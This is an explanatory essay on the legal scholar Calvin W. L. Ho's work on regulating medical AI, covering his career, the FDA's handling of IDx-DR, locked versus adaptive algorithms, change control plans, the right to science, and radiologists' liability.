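# Calvin W. L. Ho on governing AI in healthcare in Asia

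## Ho's career and his idea of governance

Calvin Wai-Loon Ho is a scholar of health law and bioethics who studies how societies regulate new medical technologies. He is an associate professor at Monash Law School in Melbourne and previously worked at universities in Singapore and Hong Kong. Since 2019, much of his writing has dealt with artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, meaning software that finds patterns in data and uses them for tasks such as checking a scan for signs of disease or predicting which patients will miss an appointment.

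Medical device regulation predates AI software and suits products such as pacemakers and X-ray machines, whose functions change little after approval. Software that keeps learning can drift away from the version a regulator examined. A doctor who relies on it may have to answer for a result that nobody in the hospital can explain, and the patient records it needs may be held in another country, under a different legal system. Ho has written on all of these problems. Many of his cases come from Asia, but he also writes at length about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

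### From legal practice to bioethics

Ho began his career as a practising lawyer. He joined the Singapore bar in 1999, qualified as a solicitor in England in 2002, and worked in London and Singapore for the firm Linklaters Allen & Gledhill. He was also an assistant director of the Legal Aid Bureau, an office of Singapore's Ministry of Law. According to Monash University, he earned a law degree at Cambridge and a master's in law at Cornell, followed by degrees in economic sociology at the London School of Economics (2008) and financial economics at SOAS (2009), and then a doctorate in law at Cornell in January 2013.

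At the National University of Singapore, Ho was Assistant Professor in the medical school's Centre for Biomedical Ethics and editor-in-chief of the journal *Asian Bioethics Review*. He also sat on public bodies, including the Singapore Nursing Board and the health ministry's advisory committees on transplantation and on genetic testing, which HKU Law (2019) mentioned when it announced his arrival at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) on 30 December 2019. He therefore had first-hand experience of expert committees, the kind of institution at the centre of his 2016 book.

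In Hong Kong, Ho was Associate Professor of law and co-director of the Centre for Medical Ethics and Law, which the law and medical faculties run together. The Centre's *AI & Digital Health* page lists sixteen articles and chapters that he wrote or co-wrote between 2019 and 2026, ten of which came out from 2020 to 2023. Karel Caals co-wrote three, according to the Centre's *Dr. Calvin Wai-Loon HO* page. Another co-author, the surgeon Gilberto Leung, was principal investigator on a 2022 grant to study medical AI in the Greater Bay Area of southern China.

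Ho has since moved to Monash, probably around December 2023, when he became a research fellow at the HKU centre and a fellow at the PHG Foundation, a health policy think tank in Cambridge. Several older online biographies still place him in Hong Kong, including *Calvin Wai-Loon Ho* on the website of CERCLE, a coalition for fair research in poor settings. AI is now only part of his work. In December 2025 he ran a workshop on drug-resistant microbes at a conference in Christchurch, according to Monash Law's *Monash Experts Shape Bioethics and Global Health Debates*.

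### Work for the World Health Organization

From 2014 to 2019, by CERCLE's dates, Ho co-headed the World Health Organization (WHO) Collaborating Centre for Bioethics in Singapore, one of the outside institutes that WHO designates to support its programmes. He is an author of WHO's 2017 guidelines on ethical issues in public health surveillance, and in 2020 he joined its working group on the ethics and governance of COVID-19. International Medical University's *Calvin Ho* also lists him in the ethics working group of the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator, the international scheme for developing and sharing tests, treatments and vaccines.

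Since January 2023 he has co-chaired WHO's expert group on social listening and infodemic management. His co-chair is Isabella Ballalai of Brazil. An infodemic is a flood of information, true and false, during a health emergency. Social listening means gathering and analysing what people say, on social media and elsewhere, to learn what worries or misleads them. The group's guidance covers how health authorities should collect, analyse and report this information.

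His part in WHO's work on AI was smaller than this record might suggest. WHO convened a separate expert group on AI for health in September 2019, and that group guided the organisation's main ethical guidance, published in 2021. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) reissued the text in 2022 as *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health*. Its acknowledgements list 21 names under the expert group, but Ho appears only among the 27 external reviewers, with HKU as his affiliation. WHO's *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health* (2023) does not credit him; the Ho in its acknowledgements is Dean Ho, of the National University of Singapore. He is also not listed as a contributor to WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024), which covers models that take in text, images and other data and generate new content. His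 papers on medical AI therefore carry his own authority and that of his co-authors, not WHO's.

### Law at the edges of bioethics

Those papers build on ideas he developed in a different field. *Juridification in bioethics* (Ho, 2016) examines how Singapore came to govern research on human pluripotent stem cells, which can turn into any kind of cell in the body and which scientists can take from early embryos. It follows events in Singapore over more than 15 years and compares them with the United States and the United Kingdom. Ho wanted to know what is "legal" about bioethics. A national ethics committee doesn't pass statutes or try cases, but its reports can look much like the work of a court or a law commission.

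Juridification is the spread of law-like forms and procedures into a field. According to Gordana Pelčić's 2018 review of *Juridification in Bioethics*, the book's chapters show this process in Singapore's Bioethics Advisory Committee. The committee compared foreign laws before it reported on egg donation and on research that mixes human and animal material. Guidelines for stem cell research took shape as a "local" script after attempts in the United Nations General Assembly to prohibit the cloning of human beings. Chimeras and hybrids, which are organisms or cells with both human and animal components, became what Ho calls regulatory placeholders because legal technique defined them well enough to be controlled.

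Ho concludes from this material that law, combined with science and ethics, helped turn bioethics into a public sphere where people could argue about embryos on common terms. It also helped form what he calls a civic epistemology, meaning the ways a society presents, tests and uses knowledge in public. According to Pelčić, Ho holds that because ethics bodies are only partly like courts, their form can give them legitimacy and still leave room for other social and political norms. His view is milder than that of many writers on juridification, who fear that legal habits will drive out all others.

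He combined ethnography at several sites with actor-network theory, a sociological approach that traces how people, documents and objects together produce a result. He paid particular attention to documents because they carry ideas from one institution to another. This kind of work is good at showing how a category arose in a particular place. It is weaker at showing how often the same thing happens elsewhere, and Singapore, a small city-state, may be an unusually tidy case. Pelčić's review summarizes the thesis sympathetically but does not test it.

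### From stem cells to software

The AI papers keep the book's broad view of what influences people's behaviour. Ho (2023), in *Implementing the human right to science in the regulatory governance*, counts as regulation any instrument, legal or not, designed to channel the behaviour of a group. He prefers the term regulatory governance because states share this work with firms, professions and civil society. In a restaurant, for example, a city inspector can close the kitchen, but the chain's own manual, the school that trained the chef and the delivery app that drops badly rated restaurants also push the cook to keep clean hands. For a medical AI system, the parties include the device regulator, the manufacturer, the hospital and the medical associations. The drawback of such a broad definition is that, with so many parties involved, it is harder to say who failed when a patient comes to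 harm.

Regulators classify much medical AI as "software as a medical device." The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, where national authorities develop common principles, uses this term for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. A phone app that checks a photograph of a mole for signs of skin cancer would qualify, but the program that controls drug flow in a hospital pump would not, because it works as part of the pump. The manufacturer's intentions matter a good deal because the forum's scheme sorts software into risk categories based on a statement the manufacturer writes.

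Ho treats the category "software as a medical device" much as he treated the chimera. In his account, regulators devised it to have something they could classify, test and monitor. He calls the result a risk object, a technology that regulators make manageable by describing it in terms of defined, calculable risks.

How much of the technology itself such a description can cover also depends on whether the algorithm is locked or adaptive. A locked algorithm stays as it was at approval, while an adaptive one keeps changing as it processes new data. On a phone, a spelling checker with a fixed dictionary is locked. A predictive keyboard is adaptive because it learns its owner's slang and the names of friends, and after a month it behaves differently from the same keyboard on someone else's phone. Locked software can still be a product of machine learning if the maker trains it and then freezes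 it before sale.

Ho's main example is IDx-DR, since renamed LumeneticsCore, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI diagnostic system to detect the disease without a clinician interpreting the images. Ho describes the algorithm as adaptive, but the version the FDA authorised was locked so that it could not keep learning. He calls this "force-fitting", since the agency knew how to judge devices with stable functions and predictable results, and IDx-DR came to market as one.

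The lock on IDx-DR was a property of the product: clinics received software that did not learn from the patients it screened. This counts against the sceptical view that classifying something as "moderate risk" simplifies it on paper without changing it. The effect is stronger than the book could show for chimeras, where a committee's definition governs what a laboratory may do with its cells but leaves the biology unchanged. Still, a company may have its own engineering reasons to freeze an algorithm before a trial, and Ho does not show what the makers of IDx-DR would have sold under different rules. His article relies on statutes, official guidance and scholarship, whereas the book drew on fieldwork.

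He also returned to a distinction he had examined in the chapter on egg donation, between risk assessment (determining how large a danger is and of what kind) and risk management (deciding what to do about it). American federal agencies formally adopted this distinction, partly to protect scientific findings from officials who might find them inconvenient. In 2023 Ho accepted that purpose but doubted that the distinction would work for devices that learn. A device that changes in use needs to be assessed repeatedly, and what it does in practice depends on hospitals and other users whom the regulator does not direct.

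Ho returns to the book's idea of a public in the same article. He points to a study of one technology in regenerative medicine, where a national bioethics platform had helped to produce the "publics" that it consulted. These publics consisted of institutions and individuals bound to them. Consultation papers brought them into relation with one another, and public meetings, conferences and feedback sessions maintained those relations. Similarly, if a town council consults residents by writing to residents' associations, the "residents" it consults will be people who belong to associations.

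This is awkward for Ho's proposal that regulators set up inclusive networks in which patients, clinicians and others share in the oversight of medical AI, a proposal he grounds in the human right to science. If the body that consults also helps to create its public, a regulator that builds such a network partly decides whose views will count as the public's. Ho sees some of the danger. He warns that interest groups may set the agenda, asks who has the legitimate power to decide which risks come first, and wants the networks to respect accountability and non-discrimination. But he does not say how a regulator should choose the members.

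## Regulating medical devices that keep learning

In *When Learning Is Continuous* (2021), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press volume, Ho asked how regulators should handle a medical device whose behaviour changes after they approve it. He argued that they could adapt the existing device rules, provided they treated oversight as a form of shared learning. Two years later he added an argument from human rights law. Both pieces start from IDx-DR, the eye-screening system.

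### How IDx-DR reached the market

Staff in an ordinary doctor's office can use IDx-DR. They photograph the back of the patient's eyes, and a computer sends the pictures to a server, where the software looks for signs of diabetic retinopathy. If it finds more than mild disease, the patient goes to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient comes back for another screening in twelve months. The version that the FDA authorised in 2018 could not assess the most severe forms of the disease, which need urgent treatment.

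Most moderate-risk devices reach the American market through the 510(k) pathway, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called the predicate. IDx-DR had no predicate. A device without one automatically falls into Class III, the group that includes pacemakers, unless the manufacturer can use the De Novo pathway. IDx-DR took this pathway, which is open to devices of low to moderate risk whose dangers the FDA understands well enough to control.

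A De Novo decision also creates a new device type, so another company's eye-screening software can now cite IDx-DR as its predicate, usually without new clinical evidence. Ho points out that problems can pass from a predicate to the devices that cite it. He cites a study in which devices whose predicates had been through a Class I recall, the most serious kind, were six times more likely to be recalled than similar devices.

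The evidence for IDx-DR came from a trial with 900 diabetic patients who had not been diagnosed with retinopathy. Investigators compared the software's results with those of a specialist reading centre. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Ho reports that IDx-DR met preset standards on both measures, but he doesn't give the percentages.

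The FDA also considered what would happen when the software was wrong. A later screening would probably catch a missed case, since the disease progresses slowly. A false alarm would send the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes should see regularly anyway.

The makers locked the software's learning function before the trial began, so the trial used a fixed program for all 900 patients. In the 2021 chapter, Ho doubts whether the trial tested the machine learning feature at all. His doubt is slightly too strong, because the trial tested what the software had already learned, though it provided no evidence about what the software might learn next.

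### The international risk grid

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum sorts software into four risk levels based on how serious the patient's condition is and what people will do with the information the software provides. Level IV is the highest, and the levels are separate from the FDA's three device classes.

| What the software does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
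|---|---|---|---|
| Informs clinical management | I | I | II |
| Drives clinical management | I | II | III |
| Treats or diagnoses | II | III | IV |

Ho's chapter gives an example from each end of the scale. Software that analyses brain images to decide treatment for an acute stroke is at Level IV, because the condition is critical and the treatment depends on the result. Software that analyses images of the eye to guide the next step in diagnosing astigmatism is at Level I, because astigmatism is not dangerous and the software only helps a clinician choose what to do next.

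The row depends on the manufacturer's stated intended use. Suppose the stroke company rewrites its statement to say that the software moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list instead of deciding treatment. The product would then count as driving clinical management and drop to Level III. If it only offered background information, it would be at Level II. The code might be identical in all three cases, and a tired doctor might rely on it just as heavily.

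Intended use can even determine whether software counts as a medical device. In 2020 South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved a Samsung phone app as a medical device because Samsung claimed it could measure blood pressure, but medical device rules did not cover the rest of the phone platform. Lee, Choi and colleagues, in *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (2026), use this case to warn of "category drift", in which repeated updates turn a wellness tool into a medical one.

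Ho's main criticism of the grid is that the forum leaves out the technology inside the software and the transparency of its inputs. A locked program and one that rewrites itself every night therefore get the same level if their makers describe the same use. This is a serious omission in a scheme meant to turn software into what Ho calls a risk object, because a program's ability to change itself is what worries regulators most.

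### Oversight after approval

A lifecycle approach fills part of this gap by extending oversight from a device's design to its withdrawal. Under the forum's principles, a manufacturer has to control every change to its software, from bug fixes to adjustments for a new operating system. It must consider the setting where people use the product, the other systems it connects to and information security. If a change alters the intended use, the manufacturer must reassess the risk level. Regulators have also introduced unique device identifiers, codes that let them trace a product from manufacture to disposal.

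The predetermined change control plan covers the larger changes that would normally require a new application. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts: the manufacturer lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks.

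For example, a company that sells skin cancer software might plan to retrain it on pictures from new phone cameras. In the plan, the company would specify the test images and the accuracy the retrained version must reach, and assess whether results could get worse for patients with dark skin. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company does not need to apply again to release a version that passes those tests. A change outside the plan may still need a new application.

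The US Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022, although Ho's article, published ten months later, still describes them as a proposal. According to Yoo's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025), the FDA issued its guidance on 4 December 2024 and the current version on 18 August 2025. The guidance's recommendations are nonbinding, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* notes. In *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics found references to change plans in only 12 of the 86 AI devices that the FDA authorised from April to June 2026.

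The 2024 guidance expressly includes software that changes its own model automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning, so American rules leave room for the kind of device Ho has in mind. But no regulator appears to have authorised a device that keeps learning by itself after release. *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring adaptive medical AI, reports that by June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, and that marketed devices are "generally locked". This is strong evidence about normal practice, but "generally" allows for exceptions.

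Other regulators are more restrictive or have yet to decide. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026) reports that China does not allow adaptive learning while a device is in use, and *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions. European device law has no explicit provision for self-learning algorithms, according to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (2026). A proposed reform would introduce change plans, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) finds that these would not accommodate open-ended learning.

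South Korea has gone further in legislation with its Digital Medical Products Act, in force since January 2025, which is one of the first statutes written for digital medical products throughout their working life. Lee and colleagues describe it as a mixture of American and European ideas. Companies can plan updates and define the tests in advance, but they must also keep records that an auditor can check. The researchers use "learning medical AI" to mean systems that change through planned updates, recalibration or drift, and they neither assume nor recommend real-time learning at the bedside. One difficulty is that the right answer is often known only much later. It may take years to establish whether a cancer program's prediction was correct, and until then the program has nothing reliable to learn from.

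In practice, regulators are dealing with a succession of locked versions. This makes Ho's proposals harder to test, because the kind of device that most needs them is not yet on the market.

### From risk to rights

Ho welcomes lifecycle oversight and change plans but thinks they involve too few people. These measures bring the regulator and the manufacturer closer together, but patients and clinicians, who see the device in use, have no established role. He writes that the older language of risk is "silent on participation".

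The FDA has considered patients in its discussions of general policy. Its patient advisory committee met to discuss AI devices in October 2020, and a year later the agency held a workshop on transparency for patients, caregivers and clinicians. But an individual change plan still goes from the manufacturer to the FDA as part of an application to sell a device, so Ho's criticism holds for decisions on individual plans.

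His remedy begins with the human right to science, which appears in Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. The right entitles everyone to enjoy the benefits of science and take part in it, and it protects the freedom of researchers. Ho concentrates on its requirement that states provide laws and institutions that make this possible.

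The UN committee that oversees the covenant has listed the main duties. States should adopt a framework law with public participation and legal remedies, and provide access to scientific applications that are critical to health. They should direct public research money to the greatest needs, train health professionals in new technologies and cooperate internationally. They must also guard against the risks of research and make sure patients receive clear information about their treatment.

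Ho then applies the right to science to medical devices that keep learning. If regulators insisted on locked products forever, patients would lose any improvements the devices learned in use, and scientists could develop the technology only in tightly controlled trials. The state would have failed to provide a suitable environment for either group. The right to science therefore supports letting such devices onto the market, but it also gives the people affected by them a claim to take part in their oversight.

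Ho proposes organising that participation through his regulatory networks, in which no member ranks above the others. He draws on the anthropologist Annelise Riles, whose fieldwork suggests that the members of a network need not share values or interests. A company that wants to sell more scanners and a patients' group that wants fewer missed diagnoses could both belong.

The members contribute a "common fund of knowledges", a phrase Ho takes from research by Mariana Valverde and colleagues on Megan's Law, the American statutes on notifying communities about sex offenders. Under these laws, a risk scale helps determine how widely officials spread the warning. Judges and prosecutors use the scale alongside their legal knowledge, although it is not a legal rule. Ho wants oversight of medical AI to be just as open to different kinds of expertise. For example, a nurse who knows that staff routinely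 dismiss a certain alert could add that information to the manufacturer's accuracy figures. Together, the members could prepare forecasts and scenarios of harm before anyone is hurt.

Megan's Law is an uncomfortable model, however. Valverde's group found that courts stressed the science behind the scale to present the law as an objective measure rather than a punishment. Mixing legal and scientific knowledge can give a disputed score more authority than it deserves, and a network that endorsed a medical algorithm could have the same effect.

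Ho proposes adding rights to risk regulation while keeping its device classes, trials and safety tests. This makes the proposal easier to adopt but leaves its legal force uncertain. The United States, whose FDA is the regulator he discusses most, has signed the covenant but never ratified it, so the duties the committee sets out do not bind the agency as treaty law.

Rights can also support a lighter approach to regulation than Ho's. Prince, Ong and colleagues (*Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health*, 2026) cite Ho's claim that states should make beneficial medical AI available. They conclude that governments must not restrict such innovation unnecessarily and may even have to invest in it. Ho, by contrast, wants more robust oversight of devices that learn. Both positions are compatible with a right to the benefits of science, so the disagreement is about which restrictions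 are necessary, which still depends largely on risk.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised setting in which a new product is tried under adjusted rules. Ho says very little about sandboxes, though they seem to fit well with his idea of networks. The 2021 chapter does not discuss them, and the 2023 article has one sentence, with a footnote, in which he suggests that a sandbox is "arguably" another form of participation through networks.

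Singapore's Health Sciences Authority has proposed a sandbox for AI software developed in public hospitals, which offers a way to examine that suggestion. According to Orissa International's *Health Sciences Authority Publishes AI Medical Software Consultation Findings* (2026), hospitals could use selected lower-risk products under controlled conditions without full registration. Global Compliance News' *Singapore HSA releases AI medical software consultation findings* (2026) reports that they would have to notify the authority first and tell patients when the software plays a part in their care. Telling patients is a useful safeguard, but it is much less than the participation Ho has in mind.

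Sandboxes have a better record of helping officials learn. An earlier Singaporean scheme for telemedicine ran from 2018 to 2021 and informed later legislation on healthcare services (Development Asia, 2026). In Britain, the Care Quality Commission ran a sandbox in 2019 and 2020 that covered digital triage and AI diagnostics and led to new inspection frameworks. *Regulatory sandboxes for AI in the majority world* recommends judging such schemes mainly by how much policymakers learn from them. That fits Ho's idea of regulation as learning, though perhaps only government employees learn from these schemes.

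### Waiting, monitoring and consent

The legal scholar Chris Reed doubts that AI needs new regulation yet. According to Ho, Reed argues that the medical profession already regulates how its members use technology, that lawmakers can adapt other rules piece by piece, and that waiting should produce better results than hurried laws based on a partial understanding. Ho gives a "qualified 'Yes'" to regulating now, partly because regulators can adapt an existing framework. He also worries that light regulation leaves private companies to set the agenda.

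Events have given both Reed and Ho some support. As Reed expected, the United States proceeded piecemeal, amending its device law instead of writing a new code for medical AI. But Ho has the better argument on timing, because Congress and the FDA created change plans before self-learning devices had reached the market, and a company planning one now knows what evidence to prepare.

Kim (2026) rejects the framework that Ho wants to adapt. He argues that the theory of equivalence is incompatible with machine learning and that treating medical AI as a device is a "critical error". Ho's complaint about "force-fitting" IDx-DR is similar, but he does not go nearly as far as Kim. The FDA is now considering a different model for generative AI, software that produces new text or images. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency may test the competence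 of these products in a way inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials, but it would still regulate them as devices.

Ho cites a more practical worry about what happens after approval. Kerstin Vokinger and colleagues see advantages in approving updates beforehand but warn that it becomes harder to understand how a device performs once it is in use. Change plans are designed for changes the manufacturer foresees, and Lee and colleagues point out that they provide less structure for unplanned ones, such as when a hospital's patients gradually become older or a new scanner produces slightly different images. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events can miss the gradual loss of accuracy that may follow, because such a loss is not a reportable event.

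Ho proposes involving patients and clinicians, which would help with some problems, such as an alarm that keeps going off for no reason, which a nurse can report. But a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 84% would be very hard for any one clinic to notice, and a patient with a missed diagnosis may not find out for years. Someone has to collect results from many hospitals and compare them with what eventually happened to the patients. Ho supports device tracking and the monitoring of real-world performance, but he doesn't explain who in a network would do this work or pay for it.

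Ho argues in the 2021 chapter that research and treatment are no longer separate domains, because a device that learns in the clinic continues the work of its trial. The hardest objection comes from some bioethicists who accept this description but draw the stricter conclusion that patients whose data the device uses are research subjects. A company that trains its software on patient records before sale is doing research, and the process is essentially the same when the software trains on new patients afterwards. Those patients would usually get the same benefit from a locked version. The additional learning mainly serves other people, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to encourage using the device on patients who don't need it.

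On this view, an ethics committee should review the learning, and patients should normally consent to it, although a committee might waive consent when the risk is low. A device that learns only for the person who uses it is an exception. For example, an implant that adjusts its seizure warnings to one patient's brain is part of that patient's treatment. If the implant also sends what it has learned to the manufacturer to improve other implants, the exception no longer applies.

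Even if the hospital is a "learning healthcare system", as Ho calls it, the patient may still take on risks and extra tests for the benefit of strangers. Ho acknowledged in 2023 that safeguards for people who help generate real-world evidence were not yet fully developed. Research ethics already has some, including independent review and the right to refuse. A seat for a patients' group in a regulatory network would not give an individual patient either protection. Ho's proposal would be stronger with both, but they would make continuous learning slower and more expensive, and some manufacturers might keep their devices locked.

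## What clinicians answer for, and why ethics needs regulation

After a regulator approves a device, a doctor still has to decide whether to act on its output. Ho, Soon and colleagues considered that decision for radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, in *Governance of automated image analysis and artificial intelligence analytics in healthcare* (2019). Two of the four authors worked at Singapore's National University Hospital, one in neurology and one in diagnostic imaging.

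Ho and his co-authors left open whether AI would make radiologists redundant, as radiologists were often told at the time, and suspected that the question distracted the profession from its responsibilities. They gave radiologists five duties: to ask whether a tool has clinical and social value, to close gaps in their own technical knowledge, to help find and remove bias, to deal with outputs that nobody can explain, and to broker a new social contract on patient data.

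Trust connects these duties. Most patients can't judge a scan, let alone the software that analysed it, so they depend on a clinician who is legally expected to act in their best interests. The paper describes how AI could unsettle this relationship. In many hospitals doctors work in shifts, and few of them follow an illness from start to finish. Software might come to provide the continuity in a patient's care, while the clinician remained ethically and legally responsible for it. Patients would then be trusting a doctor who relied partly on software, which is reasonable only if the doctor knows what the software can do.

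It is awkward to ask radiologists to judge software that may take over some of their work. Ho and his co-authors want a broad discussion that includes members of the public, but would have professional bodies start and moderate it.

### The evidence from breast screening

The paper's best example of the first duty is computer-aided detection and diagnosis (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. British and American studies had found that a radiologist using CAD detected significantly more breast cancers than one working alone, with an acceptable increase in women called back for more tests. It was unclear whether CAD offered any benefit over having two radiologists read each mammogram, as many screening programmes already do. At least one other study suggested that CAD had not improved accuracy and might have led to missed cancers.

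Ho and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A radiologist who has dismissed a shadow as harmless will probably dismiss it again when the software highlights it. A second radiologist who disagrees is harder to ignore and more likely to make sure that the patient gets a follow-up. CAD was also not cost-effective in the UK compared with double reading unless it could greatly reduce recalls.

Much stronger evidence than was available in 2019 now comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden that compared AI-supported screening with double reading. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, 53,043 women had AI-supported screening and 52,872 had standard double reading. The software determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

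Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, measured how many cancers missed by screening were found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. That works out to roughly 82 women with AI and 93 without it.

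ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this difference as a 12% reduction. The trial's main test was more modest. It was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it did. The AI group also did better on sensitivity, which was 73.8% with standard reading, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates. Earlier results from the same trial showed 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected, as ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) recounts.

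MASAI therefore answers much of the question that was open in 2019, at least for this way of using AI. Radiologists still read the mammograms, so the trial is not evidence for letting software work alone. A hospital in Singapore also can't assume it would get the same results. The 2019 paper warned that disease rates, equipment and imaging methods differ between countries, and that software can fit its training data too closely.

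### Knowledge, bias and patient data

Technical knowledge matters partly because CAD can mistake a normal structure for an abnormal one, and someone then has to spend time ruling out cancer. Drawing on recommendations from the Canadian Association of Radiologists, the paper argues that radiologists should learn how the main AI techniques work and how people prepare the training data. It also calls for guidance on how to talk to patients about the results.

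Bias can enter when the people in the training data differ from the patients a hospital treats. It can also come from medical habit. If doctors always withdraw care from patients with a certain brain injury, those patients will die, and a program trained on their records may learn to recommend withdrawing care. Adding thousands of similar records would strengthen the mistake. The paper adds that those who design and buy a system are rarely those who use it at the bedside, and their priorities may differ. For example, a manager might buy screening software to cut a waiting list, while the radiologist mainly wants to miss nothing.

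Ho and colleagues begin their discussion of patient data by explaining that medical confidentiality exists because people speak more openly to a doctor who will keep their secrets. AI developers need large collections of records, and data protection law generally stops applying once a record is sufficiently anonymous. Ho and colleagues want professional bodies to bring policymakers, civil society and the public together to agree on how far others may use health data in the public interest, with what safeguards, and who should share in the benefits. They wrote from Singapore, but the privacy laws they examine are American and European.

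A professional college can host such talks, but it has no power to make a software company keep to the outcome.

### A missed cancer

A hypothetical case illustrates the duty to deal with unexplained outputs. A radiologist hesitates over a faint shadow on a mammogram. The software rates the scan as low risk without giving a reason, and she clears the patient. Fourteen months later, the patient learns she has cancer in the same spot.

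The 2019 paper discusses such errors only briefly. CAD software draws on a very large number of small associations in its data, which makes it very hard to reconstruct why it reached a particular result. The radiologist's legal duty depends on the standard of care, the level of care and skill that a doctor owes a patient. If professional practice sets that standard, the authors write, she should be wary of relying on a recommendation that the software cannot explain.

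A court taking this approach would ask what competent radiologists would have done about the shadow. If most of them would have ordered an ultrasound, a low score that she could not interpret would be a poor defence. She would have a better defence if her professional college had endorsed using the score to settle doubtful scans.

A standard based on practice also changes with it. If screening programmes adopt AI because of MASAI, following the software may become normal, and a radiologist who overrules a correct warning may have to justify doing so. The trial showed that radiologists and software together performed well across some 53,000 women, though its results don't explain the score on one woman's scan. The paper's warning concerns missing explanations, but a court might reasonably give more weight to tested accuracy.

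The patient could also sue the manufacturer, but one missed cancer doesn't prove that the software was defective, because even good screening misses some. She would probably have to show that the software performed worse than it should have, which would require data that the company holds. The hospital may share the blame if it chose the cut-off between low and high risk.

Ho and colleagues recognise that it may be unclear whether the manufacturer or the radiologist is responsible, but do not propose how to divide liability between them. They ask professional bodies to work on this with regulators and to develop common standards for testing AI tools. In the meantime, the clinician is more exposed to liability than the manufacturer, because courts have long experience judging doctors and very little judging algorithms.

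In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, British healthcare professionals wanted clearer guidance on who is liable. Some suggested that the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, could provide it. The literature has not settled the question either. *Ethical Responsibility in Medical AI*, a review, found responsibility spread thinly across clinicians, organisations and regulators.

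### What regulation adds to an ethical checklist

One way to prepare for such cases is to list the ethical questions in advance. Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner (2020) did this in *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications*. They followed an AI tool from conception through development to clinical use, with a parallel track for evaluation and oversight, and attached questions about values to each stage. They collected most of these questions from earlier literature.

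At the conception stage, developers should state what the tool is for and disclose conflicts of interest. They should also say whether it is locked or keeps learning, and whether it assists a clinician or acts autonomously. Outsiders should be able to audit the design, the training data and the tests. The development stage raises questions about bias and how the developers obtained their data. Abràmoff had a commercial interest through his company, Digital Diagnostics, which makes the eye-screening system IDx-DR.

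Applying the list to the missed cancer raises useful questions. Did the maker sell the software as an aid to a radiologist's judgement or as a substitute for it? Who chose the cut-off, and how did they weigh missed cancers against false alarms? Choosing the cut-off involves judging which mistake is worse, even though the choice may look technical.

Char and his co-authors acknowledge that their framework is incomplete, that it does not establish "who should be responsible for what", and that it identifies ethical concerns without resolving the conflicts between them. For example, they say that transparency has to be balanced against the protection of intellectual property, but a company and a hospital may disagree about the right balance, and the framework gives neither of them authority over the other.

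Ho's response appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* the same year. His remedy, stated in the full title of *Deepening the Normative Evaluation of Machine Learning Healthcare Application* (Ho, 2020), is "complementing ethical considerations with regulatory governance". The word "complementing" implies that he wanted to add to the ethical list rather than replace it. This fits the 2019 paper, in which Ho and his co-authors discussed the philosopher Luciano Floridi's division of the digital field into ethics, regulation and governance, and chose to treat ethics and regulation as parts of governance.

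The case for combining ethics and regulation is strong. A regulator can make disclosure a condition of sale, order a recall and decide who must report a failure, but a checklist can do none of these. Regulation also needs ethics, because when a rule requires "adequate" accuracy, someone must decide what is adequate and for whom. Char, Abramoff and Feudtner, in *A Framework to Evaluate Ethical Considerations with ML-HCA Applications*, seem to accept that their list is not enough by itself, since the rest of the title describes such a framework as "valuable, even necessary, but never comprehensive".

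### A plan for kidney medicine

Ho and Caals (2021), in *A call for an ethics and governance action plan*, applied this combination to nephrology, or kidney medicine. They found that digital projects in the field had developed separately, without a consistent plan or enough data. Most AI tools were at an early stage, and researchers had not yet adequately validated them or shown that they helped patients.

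Their main proposal is an ethics and governance framework for nephrology, focused on healthcare providers and the software they work with. It should combine ethical and regulatory considerations, involve a wide range of stakeholders, and apply across clinical care, research and public health, which normally have separate rules.

Kidney care shows why those boundaries cause trouble. A hospital might use a program to predict from blood tests which patients will soon need dialysis. Researchers could use the same predictions to study why kidneys fail, and a health ministry could use them to decide where to build dialysis units. The same blood tests would then fall under three sets of rules, and a patient who agreed to treatment may never have thought about their use in research or planning.

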